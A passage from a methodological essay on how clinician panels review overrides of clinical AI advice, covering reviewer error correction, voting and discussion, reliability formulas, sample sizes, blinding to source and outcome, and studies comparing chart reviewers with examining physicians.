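true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For hospital A this gives (0.65 − 0.30) ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, but dividing by 0.50 also doubles the margin of error.

The distortion is worst when one verdict is rare. If only 5% of overrides were inappropriate, the same reviewers would report 22.5%, because they would wrongly judge a fifth of the appropriate ones to be inappropriate. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found the same problem in estimates of preventable deaths. In their simulations, a majority vote of three reviewers could overestimate the rate by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as the average of 50 reviewers. They warn that overestimation is generally a problem when the true rate is below about 20% and reviewers are only moderately reliable.

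Reviewers can also miss most of the cases they are looking for. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians each rated the same 480 deaths in Ottawa from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). A statistical model then used the pattern of ratings to sort the deaths into two groups, one of which the researchers called "possibly preventable". This group contained 8.4% of the deaths. Individual reviewers scored only about 25% of the deaths in this group above 50, and 0.6% of the rest, so fewer than 3% of all ratings were above 50.

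This kind of model, called latent class analysis, is attractive for override studies because it needs no reference standard. Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* reviews methods that, under certain conditions, estimate sensitivity and specificity when the true classification is unknown. With three or more independent ratings per case, the pattern of agreement contains enough information to make these estimates.

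The usual model assumes that, among cases of the same true type, reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. Override reviews will often violate this assumption. If the physician saw that the patient was breathing easily but didn't write it down, no reviewer will know this, and all of them may reject the same sound decision. Under the model, their agreement will count as evidence that they were right. The model's groups can also be hard to interpret when reviewers disagree a lot. In Ottawa the model separated the groups poorly, and Kobewka and colleagues caution that only some of the "possibly preventable" deaths could have been prevented.

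### Votes, third reviewers and consensus

When reviewers disagree, researchers have to combine the verdicts into one result. They can average independent scores, take a majority vote, bring in a third reviewer or have the reviewers discuss the case until they agree.

For a yes-or-no question, bringing in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three, provided the third judges independently. When the first two agree, a third vote can't change the outcome. At hospital A, the first two reviewers would disagree on about 35 of every 100 overrides, so the hospital would need about 235 reviews instead of 300.

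Majority voting helps if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. With three reviewers like those above, sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% and specificity from 70% to 78%. The reported shares become 69% for hospital A and 42% for hospital B, which are closer to the true 70% and 30%, but the gap between the hospitals is still too small. Voting would improve accuracy less with real reviewers, because some cases are hard for everyone.

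A vote also discards information, because an override that two of three reviewers approved counts the same as one that all three approved. Averaged scores preserve that difference, and a study can report how many of its verdicts were close.

Sometimes a second reviewer checks only one kind of verdict. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 doctors reviewed patient records and discussed with an expert reviewer every death that seemed at all avoidable. The aim was to reduce false alarms, which is reasonable when avoidable deaths are rare. But they did not discuss deaths that the first reviewer wrongly considered unavoidable, so the procedure was more likely to lower the count of avoidable deaths than to raise it. An override study that sent only "inappropriate" verdicts to a senior clinician would be similarly biased in the physicians' favour.

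In 2000, Hofer and colleagues tested whether discussion reduces disagreement between reviewers. Thirteen physicians wrote 741 reviews of 95 records of hospital patients with serious complications such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. They first rated each record alone, then discussed it in pairs, corrected factual errors and rated it again.

| Reliability | Before discussion | After discussion |
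|---|---|---|
| *Did medical care cause the problem?* | | |
| Within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| *How good was the care overall?* | | |
| Within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement between the two physicians in a pair, but barely increased agreement between different pairs who had discussed the same record. Even before discussing a case, partners agreed more with each other than with outsiders, probably because working together had taught them each other's standards. Measuring agreement only within pairs would have overstated the benefit of discussion.

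In Norway, Holman and colleagues similarly found that team decisions were not significantly more consistent than individual ones, even though meeting as a team takes more staff time. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for team decisions was between 0.39 and 0.58.

Reviewers can also agree after discussion because the same source persuaded them. Shin and colleagues had three radiologists independently score 1,200 chatbot answers to questions about X-rays and other scans. For 65 answers with conflicting scores, the three met with a senior colleague and read the scores and reasoning of another AI model that had graded them. The radiologists' agreement on these answers, measured by AC1, rose from 0.13 to 0.85, and they adopted the AI grader's view about 90% of the time.

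The AI may well have pointed out real mistakes that the radiologists had overlooked, but the rise in AC1 can't show that, because they had all just read the same argument. The panel's verdicts then became the reference standard, and the AI grader matched it on 90.5% of answers. That figure somewhat overstates the grader's accuracy, because the grader had influenced the verdicts.

Discussion is still useful for catching errors of fact, such as a test result that one reviewer didn't see. Studies can keep this benefit and still show how much reviewers disagreed at first by having them score each case before and after they talk, and reporting agreement for both sets of scores. The Cedars-Sinai study published a kappa only for the final scores.

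### More reviewers, and different ones

Averaging more independent reviewers makes the result more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Number of reviewers | One reviewer's reliability is 0.25 | One reviewer's reliability is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
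| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The left column roughly matches the studies of hospital deaths. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues conclude that a verdict on a single death would need about 12 independent reviews to reach a reliability of 0.8. A systematic review led by Manaseki-Holland gives a range of 8 to 17 reviews for high-stakes decisions when kappa is 0.35. Hospitals will not routinely ask 12 physicians to review one override, so they should be very reluctant to punish a clinician, or to treat the software as wrong, based on only two or three reviews.

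The formula is also a quick check on published figures. Kobewka and colleagues report a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four. The formula gives 0.39 for four reviewers when the reliability of one is 0.14, so at least one of the two published figures appears to be wrong.

Adding reviewers doesn't correct a bias that all of them share. If every reviewer believes that a patient with recurrent urinary infections must always have a urine culture, 50 of them will mark down a physician who sensibly skipped it, and the reliability of their average rating will be close to 1.

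In Holman and colleagues' study, adding clinicians from the same centre raised reliability less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. One clinician's rating had a reliability of 0.51. Two clinicians from the same centre reached 0.62 rather than the predicted 0.67, and three reached 0.67 rather than 0.75, because colleagues share their centre's habits. The study's variance estimates suggest that even an unlimited number of clinicians from one centre would not exceed about 0.81, but that three clinicians from three different centres would reach the predicted 0.75.

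Some of those habits may reflect a centre's capacity more than medical judgement. Four of the teams put no patients in the low-priority group. Holman and colleagues suggest that a centre without room for such patients may refuse them, and one with spare capacity may move them up to high priority. Reviewers of overrides could likewise be judging by what their own hospital can offer.

Drawing reviewers from a wider mix of hospitals won't remove a bias that the whole profession shares. When Hayward and Hofer published their low estimate of preventable deaths, a researcher from one of the earlier studies replied in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001). The researcher argued that the earlier, high estimates were notorious by then, and that many of the new reviewers may have wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. This was conjecture,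 but no agreement statistic could have refuted it. Reviewers who all distrust AI, or all admire it, would also agree with one another, which is one reason for source blinding.

Agreement also depends on the reviewers' profession and specialty. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of research funded by a US government agency, describes nurses and physicians who reviewed the same medical records. Their agreement was only fair to moderate on whether the patient had had complications, and little better than chance on the quality of care.

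Physicians from different specialties can also differ systematically in their judgments. In the RAND/UCLA method, a common way of deciding when a procedure is appropriate, a panel of about nine physicians rates its appropriateness for many hypothetical patients on a scale from 1 to 9. The panel then discusses the ratings and rates again, without having to agree. Physicians who perform a procedure have tended to consider it appropriate for more patients than those who don't.

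In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, both reviewers were emergency physicians. They regularly see patients with clots in the lung, while a general practitioner sees far more patients with strained muscles and might have been more willing to approve the advice to rest at home. A panel of only emergency physicians would probably have a higher kappa than a mixed one, but that wouldn't make its standard the right one for a virtual clinic. A mixed panel that reports its verdicts by specialty at least lets readers see how much the choice of reviewers affected the result.

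### How many cases?

Even perfect reviewers see only a sample of a hospital's overrides. If they judge 200 randomly chosen overrides and find 60% appropriate, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points either way. To halve it, the hospital would need 800 cases.

This calculation treats the 200 verdicts as independent, but verdicts by the same reviewer are related, because a strict reviewer lowers the result for every case they read. Multiplying the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) allows for this, where m is the number of cases per reviewer and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences in reviewers' strictness. In the two studies of hospital deaths, ρ was between 7% and 17%, depending on the country and the scale. The margins below assume a ρ of 10% and one review per case.

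| Reviewers | Cases each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | ±7 points |
| 20 | 10 | ±9 points |
| 10 | 20 | ±12 points |
| 4 | 50 | ±16 points |

With four reviewers, the margin would still be about 15 points even if each of them read thousands of cases, because the result would depend on which four people the hospital recruited. These wider margins apply when the hospital wants to know what clinicians in general would think of its overrides. If it wants only the opinion of those four, the 7-point margin still applies.

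To estimate the overall share of appropriate overrides from a fixed number of reviews, it is usually better to have many reviewers read many different cases once than to have a few cases read many times. The systematic review led by Manaseki-Holland estimates that 200 to 300 reviews per hospital could be enough to distinguish reliably between hospitals by their preventable deaths, even though a single verdict is so unreliable. Some cases still need two or more independent reviews so that the hospital can measure how well reviewers agree and correct for their mistakes. The hospital should pick those cases at random, because if it double-checks only the overrides that looked difficult, its reviewers will seem to agree less than they do across all overrides.

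## How blinding and information change a reviewer's verdict

Adding more reviewers does not remove a bias that all reviewers share. A research team is more likely to prevent the bias by leaving the information that triggers it out of the case file. In a review of overrides, the team can leave out four things, but each omission has a drawback.

| What the team hides | Error it helps prevent | What reviewers may lose |
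|---|---|---|
| The source of each plan | Favouring AI or marking it down | The clinician's reasons, if they reveal the source |
| The fact that the clinician overrode the software | Siding with a colleague, or presuming a mistake | Any chance to judge how the clinician handled the advice |
| The patient's outcome | Hindsight | Later evidence about facts that the record omits |
| Other reviewers' opinions | Following the first opinion they read | Corrections of factual slips |

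A study team can hide any of this information from reviewers and show the rest. The senior specialists at the Münster eye clinic knew neither decision. The reviewers of urgent care at Cedars-Sinai knew which plan came from the software but not who the physician was.

The override is the hardest thing to hide, because two different plans side by side reveal a disagreement. Showing each reviewer only one plan solves this, but then nobody compares the plans directly. The team could also mix in pairs where clinicians wrote both plans, so that reviewers can't assume one came from software.

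Many evaluations don't even report whether raters were blinded. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people rated the output of language models. Of these, 41 reported blinding, 20 did not blind, and 80 did not report either way.

### Identical advice under two labels

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a source label is to give clinicians identical advice and tell some that it came from AI and others that it came from a person. In a 2023 experiment, 83 psychiatrists and residents, most of them at one Canadian hospital, read notes on four visits by a fictional patient with depression. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation, some of them deliberately wrong. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the rest that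 the patient's psychiatrist had written them.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Labelled AI | Labelled psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Incorrect recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 |

The small difference for incorrect recommendations could easily be due to chance. It doesn't establish that the label stops mattering when the advice is bad, because the test of that idea fell short of significance (p = 0.079). Ratings near the bottom of a scale also leave little room for a difference.

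A gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points is large compared with the differences found in reviews of real advice. In Adana, the tumour board's recommendations scored about 0.2 points higher than ChatGPT's. If the two oncologists had known the source and reacted to it as the psychiatrists did, that difference would have been about three times as large.

The human label also implied that the summary came from a psychiatrist who had met the patient, and a reader may reasonably trust that person's summary more. The experiment therefore can't separate distrust of AI from respect for someone who knows the patient. Showing reviewers of overrides the label "treating physician" would create the same problem.

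A randomized study of internal medicine faculty found no such preference. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from AI or a specialist.

A comparison from Soroka University Medical Center in southern Israel seems to agree, but it is weaker evidence than its title suggests. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians put 25 questions about their own patients to three AI systems and rated the 75 answers. Later the same physicians submitted 25 new questions. Researchers put these to the same systems and had a person answer them too. The physicians then rated all the answers without knowing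 the source. The AI answers had a median score of 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

Knowledge of the source was only one of the differences between the stages. The questions were new, and someone else typed them into the software. In the first stage the physicians could ask each system up to ten questions about a case until they were satisfied, which may have improved the answers or their opinion of them. If so, a dislike of AI could have lowered the ratings by a similar amount without changing the medians. The study was also small. By the more cautious of the researchers' two calculations, it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about half a point, so it might have missed an effect as large as the one among the psychiatrists.

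The results that conflict are therefore those from the psychiatrists and the internal medicine faculty. The quality of the AI model can't explain the psychiatrists' preference, because they read the same text under both labels. Physicians' expectations of AI may have changed, though. Most of the psychiatrists had little or no familiarity with AI methods, and a similar group might be less wary after three more years of chatbots. The task may also matter, since a good summary of a psychiatric visit depends on a sense of what is important to the patient, while guidelines answer many of the questions put to a medical specialist. The label "the patient's own psychiatrist" is also more flattering than "a specialist". Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies one factor at a time.

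Uncertainty about the size and direction of label bias is a reason to hide the source from reviewers. If the bias were always the same, a study could subtract it afterwards. Even a bias that averaged zero across all physicians could distort a small panel's verdict. Suppose half of all physicians mark AI down by half a point and the other half mark it up by the same amount. Two randomly chosen reviewers will lean the same way half of the time, and their average score will then be off by half a point.

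The wording of the review question may reduce the label's influence. The psychiatrists' preference for the human label was smaller when they rated whether a summary was accurate or included the important facts, which they could check against the full note. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment with laypeople, found a similar pattern. After setting aside the experiment's other factors, the label (human nurse, AI nurse or ChatGPT) accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible the advice seemed, but only about 1% of the variation in whether participants thought the person in the story should take it. A review form that asks whether a plan leaves out a necessary test is probably less prone to label bias than one that asks how good the plan is.

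### Could the reviewers tell anyway?

Removing the labels doesn't stop reviewers from working out the source. A study can check this by asking them to guess, with "don't know" as an option, and summarising the guesses with Bang's blinding index. Researchers calculate the index separately for the AI's plans and the clinicians' plans:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know".

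It runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. These invented patterns show why the two values need to be read together.

| How reviewers answer | AI's plans | Clinicians' plans |
|---|---|---|
| They guess at random | 0 | 0 |
| They always say "clinician" | −1 | 1 |
| They always guess, and are right 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They say "don't know" half of the time, and are right on 70% of the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 |

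Reviewers who always answer "clinician" produce the most extreme values possible, even though they can't tell the plans apart. Two clearly positive values suggest that reviewers can tell them apart. Researchers usually accept values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, but the reviewers in the last row meet that standard even though they are right 70% of the time when they make a guess.

*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the index in a randomized trial. Their software selects standard views from an ultrasound video of a newborn's brain and diagnoses severe lesions. For each examination, a senior radiologist received views and a diagnosis from either the software or a junior radiologist, chosen at random. The senior radiologist guessed the source and then made a fresh diagnosis.

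The three senior radiologists guessed correctly 407 times (26.8%) and wrongly 378 times (24.9%), and were uncertain 734 times (48.3%). The published index is very close to zero for both the software (0.007) and the junior radiologists (−0.031). The minus sign seems to come from how the researchers coded the guesses. An index of 0.007 means about 5 more correct guesses than wrong ones, and 0.031 without the minus sign means about 24 more, which together match the actual surplus of 29. With the published signs, wrong guesses would outnumber correct ones.

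The senior radiologists changed 5.5% of the software's diagnoses and 20.7% of the junior radiologists'. They could hardly tell the two apart, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the difference. A 2023 trial of heart ultrasound by He and colleagues used a similar design. Cardiologists reviewed estimates of the heart's pumping function made by AI or by sonographers, the technicians who perform the scans.

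The order of the questions can affect the index. Lin and colleagues asked for the guess first, which makes reviewers think about the source just before they judge the case. Asking afterwards avoids this, but the verdict may then influence the guess. A reviewer who admires AI will attribute the better plan to it, and if the AI's plans really are better, these guesses will be right more often than chance, which raises the index even if nothing in the presentation revealed the source. Asking reviewers why they made each guess helps to distinguish guesses based on the plan's quality from those based on its writing style.

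Wrong guesses can also affect verdicts. A reviewer who distrusts AI may mark down a physician's plan, thinking a machine wrote it. When guesses are no better than chance, these mistakes affect physician and AI plans about equally, so they add noise without favouring either.

### What gives a language model away

Treatment plans written in prose are much harder to disguise than a few ultrasound images and a choice between "severe" and "not severe", which contain little personal style. In the invented case of the woman with chest pain, most physicians would immediately recognize which plan came from the software. The physician's note might read "MSK chest pain, tender on palp. Ibuprofen, rest, call a.m." The software's recommendation might run to three paragraphs of complete sentences, with headings, a list of possible diagnoses and a reminder to seek help if the symptoms get worse.

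The usual remedy is to rewrite both plans in one format. Ben Shitrit and colleagues matched the layout, length and language style of the answers in their blinded stage. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares explanations from competing systems that match patients to clinical trials. A language model, instructed not to add clinical inferences, rewrote the explanations into the same kind of prose before other language models judged them.

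Rewriting makes the decisions easier to compare, but it can also change them. Suppose the template for the chest pain case has four headings: diagnosis, treatment, referral and follow-up. The software's paragraph on blood clots becomes "refer to emergency department" and loses the argument that might have convinced a reviewer. The physician's "tender on palp" is the best evidence for his plan, but leaving it in reveals the source because it suggests that the writer examined the patient. If the template also asks for alternatives, a blank field would identify him, so someone would have to fill it in afterwards, as in the lung cancer study in Bucharest.

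Cutting the texts to equal length also removes some of their faults. A long answer may put its one urgent instruction on the second page, where a busy clinician could miss it, but reviewers who read a summary won't see that problem. A review that uses templates therefore compares decisions and can't show how well either text would work in a clinic. Someone outside the panel should check every rewritten plan against the original, especially the doses and conditions such as "only if the pain persists".

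Even after the reformatting at Soroka, the physicians rated the human-written answers higher than the AI's for reliability, new information and clarity. The human answers may have been better, or the reformatting may have left clues to who wrote them. The differences may also be due to chance. Their p-values were between 0.010 and 0.042, and the form had eight questions, so none of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

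Blinding did not make these physicians check facts. About 65% of the references from one of the AI systems, OpenAI's o1, did not exist, but this did not lower its ratings. MedINT sells clinical AI with human validation, and its staff worked on the study. The company announced in a press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), that language models "frequently miss critical clinical nuances". The study did not assess clinical accuracy, so it can't support that claim. It does show that blinded physicians can give high ratings to a system that invents sources, so a careful team would have someone verify the references separately.

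### Knowing how the patient did

Caplan, Posner and Cheney showed in 1991 that the outcome of a case can change reviewers' opinion of the care. They gave anaesthetists case descriptions in two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

This result can come from outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out, or from hindsight bias, which is overestimating how predictable the outcome was. A reviewer who knows that the woman with chest pain had a clot in her lung may read "pain on breathing in" as an obvious warning, although many people with that symptom have only strained a muscle. Hindsight bias is harder to resist because the reviewer believes that anyone would have seen the danger.

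Suppose a physician overrides the AI's recommendation and sends home 100 patients whose records look the same, and three of them turn out to have a clot. Reviewers who don't know the outcomes have to give all 100 decisions the same verdict, but reviewers who do know them may approve 97 and fault the other three. The hospital would then report that 97% of these overrides were appropriate, when that figure is only the share of patients who didn't have a clot.

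Outcomes are particularly misleading in a review of overrides. If a patient does badly after an override, the software's plan looks better because it was never tried. No record shows the 97 needless trips to an emergency department that its advice would have caused. If the patient does well, the physician gets the credit, even if the override was a foolish risk.

Cutting the file off at the time of the decision helps hide the outcome, but later information can still appear on earlier pages. An electronic record may show a current list of diagnoses beside an old note, and "pulmonary embolism" in that list would undo the blinding. The way the hospital selects cases can also reveal the outcome. If it reviews only overrides that led to a complaint or an emergency admission, reviewers will soon realise that every case ended badly. Including overrides after which nothing went wrong makes the outcome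 harder to guess. This doesn't work for reviews of hospital deaths, because reviewers know before they open the record that the patient died.

### Reading other opinions first

The paper on VERDICT, software for matching patients to clinical trials, includes a small audit that shows how far a clinician's verdicts can move. To determine which of 552 patient-trial pairs were a match, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each pair under five differently worded prompts and took the majority verdict. One clinician then judged 32 of the pairs without seeing GPT-5's verdicts.

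The clinician disagreed with GPT-5 on 15 of the 32 cases. For each, the researchers showed the clinician both verdicts, the reasoning from all five GPT-5 runs, and up to three further explanations supporting GPT-5's answer. The clinician could revise the original verdict, keep it, or call the case ambiguous.

| Clinician's final answer on the 15 disagreements | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Revised the verdict | 4 |
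| Called the case ambiguous | 10 |
| Kept the original verdict | 1 |

Agreement was 17 out of 32 (53%) before this second look. Afterwards it was 97% if ambiguous pairs count as agreement, 81% if each counts as half, and 66% if they count as disagreement. The paper omits the 66% figure on the grounds that the clinician accepted GPT-5's reading of the ambiguous cases as defensible, but by the same definition the clinician's original reading was defensible too. None of these percentages can be applied to all 552 pairs, because the researchers deliberately picked many cases where the matching systems and GPT-5 had disagreed.

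The second look showed that most of the ambiguous cases depended on what to do when a record doesn't mention a condition that the trial requires. The patient is ineligible on a strict reading, but a looser one lets the trial's staff check the condition at the first visit. The clinician and GPT-5 had been applying different rules to the same facts, and a written rule before the first round would have prevented many of the disagreements.

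However, the second look is a lopsided test of GPT-5's verdicts. All of the added arguments supported GPT-5, and the clinician reconsidered only the disagreements. Hadgu criticized the same flaw in discrepant analysis, since rechecking only the disputed cases can raise agreement but never lower it. A fairer audit would also have reopened some of the 17 agreements and shown the clinician arguments against them. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a second blinded review, and point to the one unchanged verdict as proof that the clinician was free to disagree. One case out of 15 is weak evidence of that, although the ten answers of "ambiguous" suggest that the clinician wasn't simply giving in.

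*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Taiwan of software that marks lesions in photographs of the mouth as green, yellow or red, with red meaning that the patient should see a specialist. Three specialists independently reviewed 4,283 images from 602 people, knowing from the start how the software had classified each image. Their agreement before any discussion was very high, with an AC1 of 0.981 and a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two reviewers) of 0.921.

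The shared information probably accounts for some, but not all, of that agreement. The specialists still rejected 56 of the software's 68 red flags and found four high-risk lesions that it had not marked red.

The images that the software marked green pose the greater danger, because a specialist who expects to find nothing may look less carefully. A lesion that both the software and the specialists miss is not counted. The study reports that the software caught 12 of 16 high-risk lesions (75%), but if both had missed four more, the true figure would be 60%. Liu and colleagues describe their reference standard as unblinded and call for further studies with blinded assessment. A simple improvement would be to have the specialists judge a random sample of the images without the colours, and compare how many lesions they find with and without them.

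### Reasons that a fair reviewer needs

Full blinding can introduce its own bias, in favour of the software. Suppose the physician of the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung withheld anticoagulants because of the patient's bad experiences with them. If the research team deletes that reason because it reveals that the decision came from a clinician, reviewers will see an unexplained failure to treat. Such deletions weaken the case for the software's advice much less, because reviewers can usually find the facts behind it elsewhere in the record.

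But the reason a clinician gives for an override is not always the real one. Clinicians often write it after deciding, and some pick whichever reason closes the window fastest. In the study of drug interaction alerts near Boston, clinicians who promised to monitor the patient usually didn't.

A good explanation can also win approval for a bad decision. In a separate part of *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a clinician compared anonymous explanations from competing systems and preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons, with five ties. VERDICT's explanations won or tied even in the group of cases where its decision contradicted GPT-5's verdict and the competitor's did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the explanations are useful in themselves, but in a review of overrides, an eloquent physician or a fluent chatbot could gain the same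 advantage.

The team can reduce the problem by separating facts from arguments. "The patient has had bad experiences with anticoagulants" is a fact, so the team can move it into the case description, where the reviewer can consider it for both plans without learning who wrote either. "I judged the risk of bleeding to be greater than the risk of another clot" is an argument, and the team can withhold it until the reviewer has given a first opinion.

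Moving facts into the description creates a smaller difficulty, because reviewers may then judge the software's plan by information it lacked. That is appropriate if they want to know which plan was better for the patient, but not if they want to know how well the software used its data. The Münster team addressed this by having its specialists grade each case at three levels of information.

### Recording two verdicts

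A two-stage review can keep the benefits of blinding and still give the clinician a hearing. It could work as follows.

1. The reviewer works alone with a file that ends at the time of the decision. It contains both plans in the same format and in random order, without labels, arguments or outcome.
2. The reviewer rates each plan separately, guesses its source and submits the form. Nobody can change these answers later.
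3. The team reveals which plan came from the clinician, whether the clinician had seen the software's advice, and the reasons on both sides.
4. The reviewer rates both plans again and notes what caused any change: a new fact, an argument, or second thoughts.

The outcome and the other reviewers' opinions stay hidden throughout. Every case goes through both stages, including those where the reviewer favoured the clinician at first, so that verdicts can move in either direction.

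Suppose a hospital reviews 100 overrides in this way and gets these results for the clinicians' plans.

| | Acceptable in stage two | Unacceptable in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable in stage one** | 52 | 3 |
| **Unacceptable in stage one** | 20 | 25 |

The share of acceptable overrides rises from 55% to 72%. If the forms show that 14 of the 20 improved verdicts depended on a fact missing from the file, the hospital has a documentation problem, and software that relies on the same records will keep giving advice that clinicians rightly reject. The other six depended on the physician's argument, which may have taught the reviewer something or may merely have been well written. A second reviewer could look at these cases more closely. In the three verdicts that got worse, the physician's explanation might have revealed a mistake, such as a misread laboratory result.

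Some reviewers will change their verdicts just because they are looking at a case again. To measure this, the team can show them a random sample of cases a second time without any new information. If they change 5% of those verdicts, about five of the 23 changes in the table would probably have happened without the reasons.

The second stage takes extra time, though less than the first because the reviewer already knows the file. It also removes the source blinding, so any bias for or against AI can enter then. The team should therefore use the stage-one verdicts to compare the software with the clinicians. The stage-two verdicts are better for deciding whether a particular physician acted reasonably. The team should say in advance which stage's verdicts will answer which question.

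## Reviewers' verdicts checked against examination, tests and follow-up

Even a well-blinded reviewer usually sees only the patient's file. To see how much this matters, researchers can compare reviewers' verdicts with those of a physician who examined the patient, with laboratory tests, or with what later happened to the patient.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, checked reviewers' verdicts against examination and tests at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Academic physicians who read about the patients thought that advice from a language model had clearly improved the patients' care plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The study is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed.

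### Two plans for each patient

A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. The language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. The study therefore recorded each health worker's decisions before they saw the advice. Neither version of the plan affected the patient's care, because a physician at the clinic examined the patient separately, made a new plan and provided the treatment.

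Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Later that day or the next, the physician read the results and rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order. For each plan, the physician estimated how much harm the patient would have suffered if that plan had been used instead of the physician's own.

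Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

For almost the first four weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first. Physicians judged whichever plan came first more harshly, so the revised plans would have looked better than they were. Abaluck and colleagues therefore analyzed physicians' ratings only for the 491 patients seen after the correction, and registered this decision when they found the error. Ratings were available for 450 of them. Comparisons that didn't depend on ratings still used all 660 patients.

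The physicians identified the revised plan correctly for 50% of patients and wrongly for 36%, and were unsure about the rest. They tended to prefer the plan they believed was AI-assisted, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

### Same patients, different verdicts

The on-site physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, so the model could have improved many of them. The table shows how much its feedback changed the ratings, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The academic physicians, who worked at a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, rated only 59 patients, with two reviewers for each.

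| Effect of the feedback | On-site physicians, 450 patients | On-site physicians, 59 patients | Academic physicians, same 59 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan has any error | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |
| Short-term harm | −1.8 (−5.1 to 1.5) | −5.0 (−17.2 to 7.2) | −12.5 (−21.1 to −3.9) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.1) | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) |
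| Judged the less harmful plan | 2.8 (−3.7 to 9.3) | −7.1 (−30.4 to 16.2) | 25.4 (12.5 to 38.3) |

The first column is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit, as judged by the on-site physicians. It is compatible with a reduction of about 4 percentage points in the share of plans with an error, but not with one of 10. The physicians did see small improvements in some parts of the plans. The share with a missing drug fell by 2.5 points and the share with missing care instructions by 2.2 points. The number of tests they considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

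The academic physicians' intervals may be too narrow. The paper says its calculation allows for two reviewers rating the same patient, but elsewhere it describes a method that would not. At worst, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide, and the improvements in the last column would still be statistically significant.

The clearest disagreement is over which plan was less harmful. The two groups reported similar improvements in long-term harm, but only the academic physicians' estimate was precise enough to be statistically significant.

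### Why the reviewers disagreed

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently. The 25-point preference is therefore little evidence about the clinics' other patients. Selection can't fully explain why the two groups disagreed, because they rated the same patients. But it probably exaggerates their disagreement, since some of the on-site physicians' extreme ratings will have been flukes that no other reviewer would repeat. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of at most 0.06 for short-term harm and 0.20 to 0.29 for which plan was better.

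Another possibility is that the model improved the notes more than the care. Health workers said it had improved their documentation in 95% of visits, and a more complete note may impress a reader who never met the patient. The on-site physicians read the same notes, but could compare them with what they had seen. The study can't show how much this mattered, because reviewers never rated the same plan in a better-written and a worse-written version.

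The academic physicians may also have missed things that the on-site physician noticed but didn't write down, such as a patient's reluctance to take a daily pill for years. They did have the physician's note and all the test results, so they knew considerably more than most chart reviewers do.

The groups also had different training and probably different priorities. The academic physicians had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, and the difference seemed to come mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often led health workers to act on it, and the academic physicians expected more benefit from this than the on-site physicians did.

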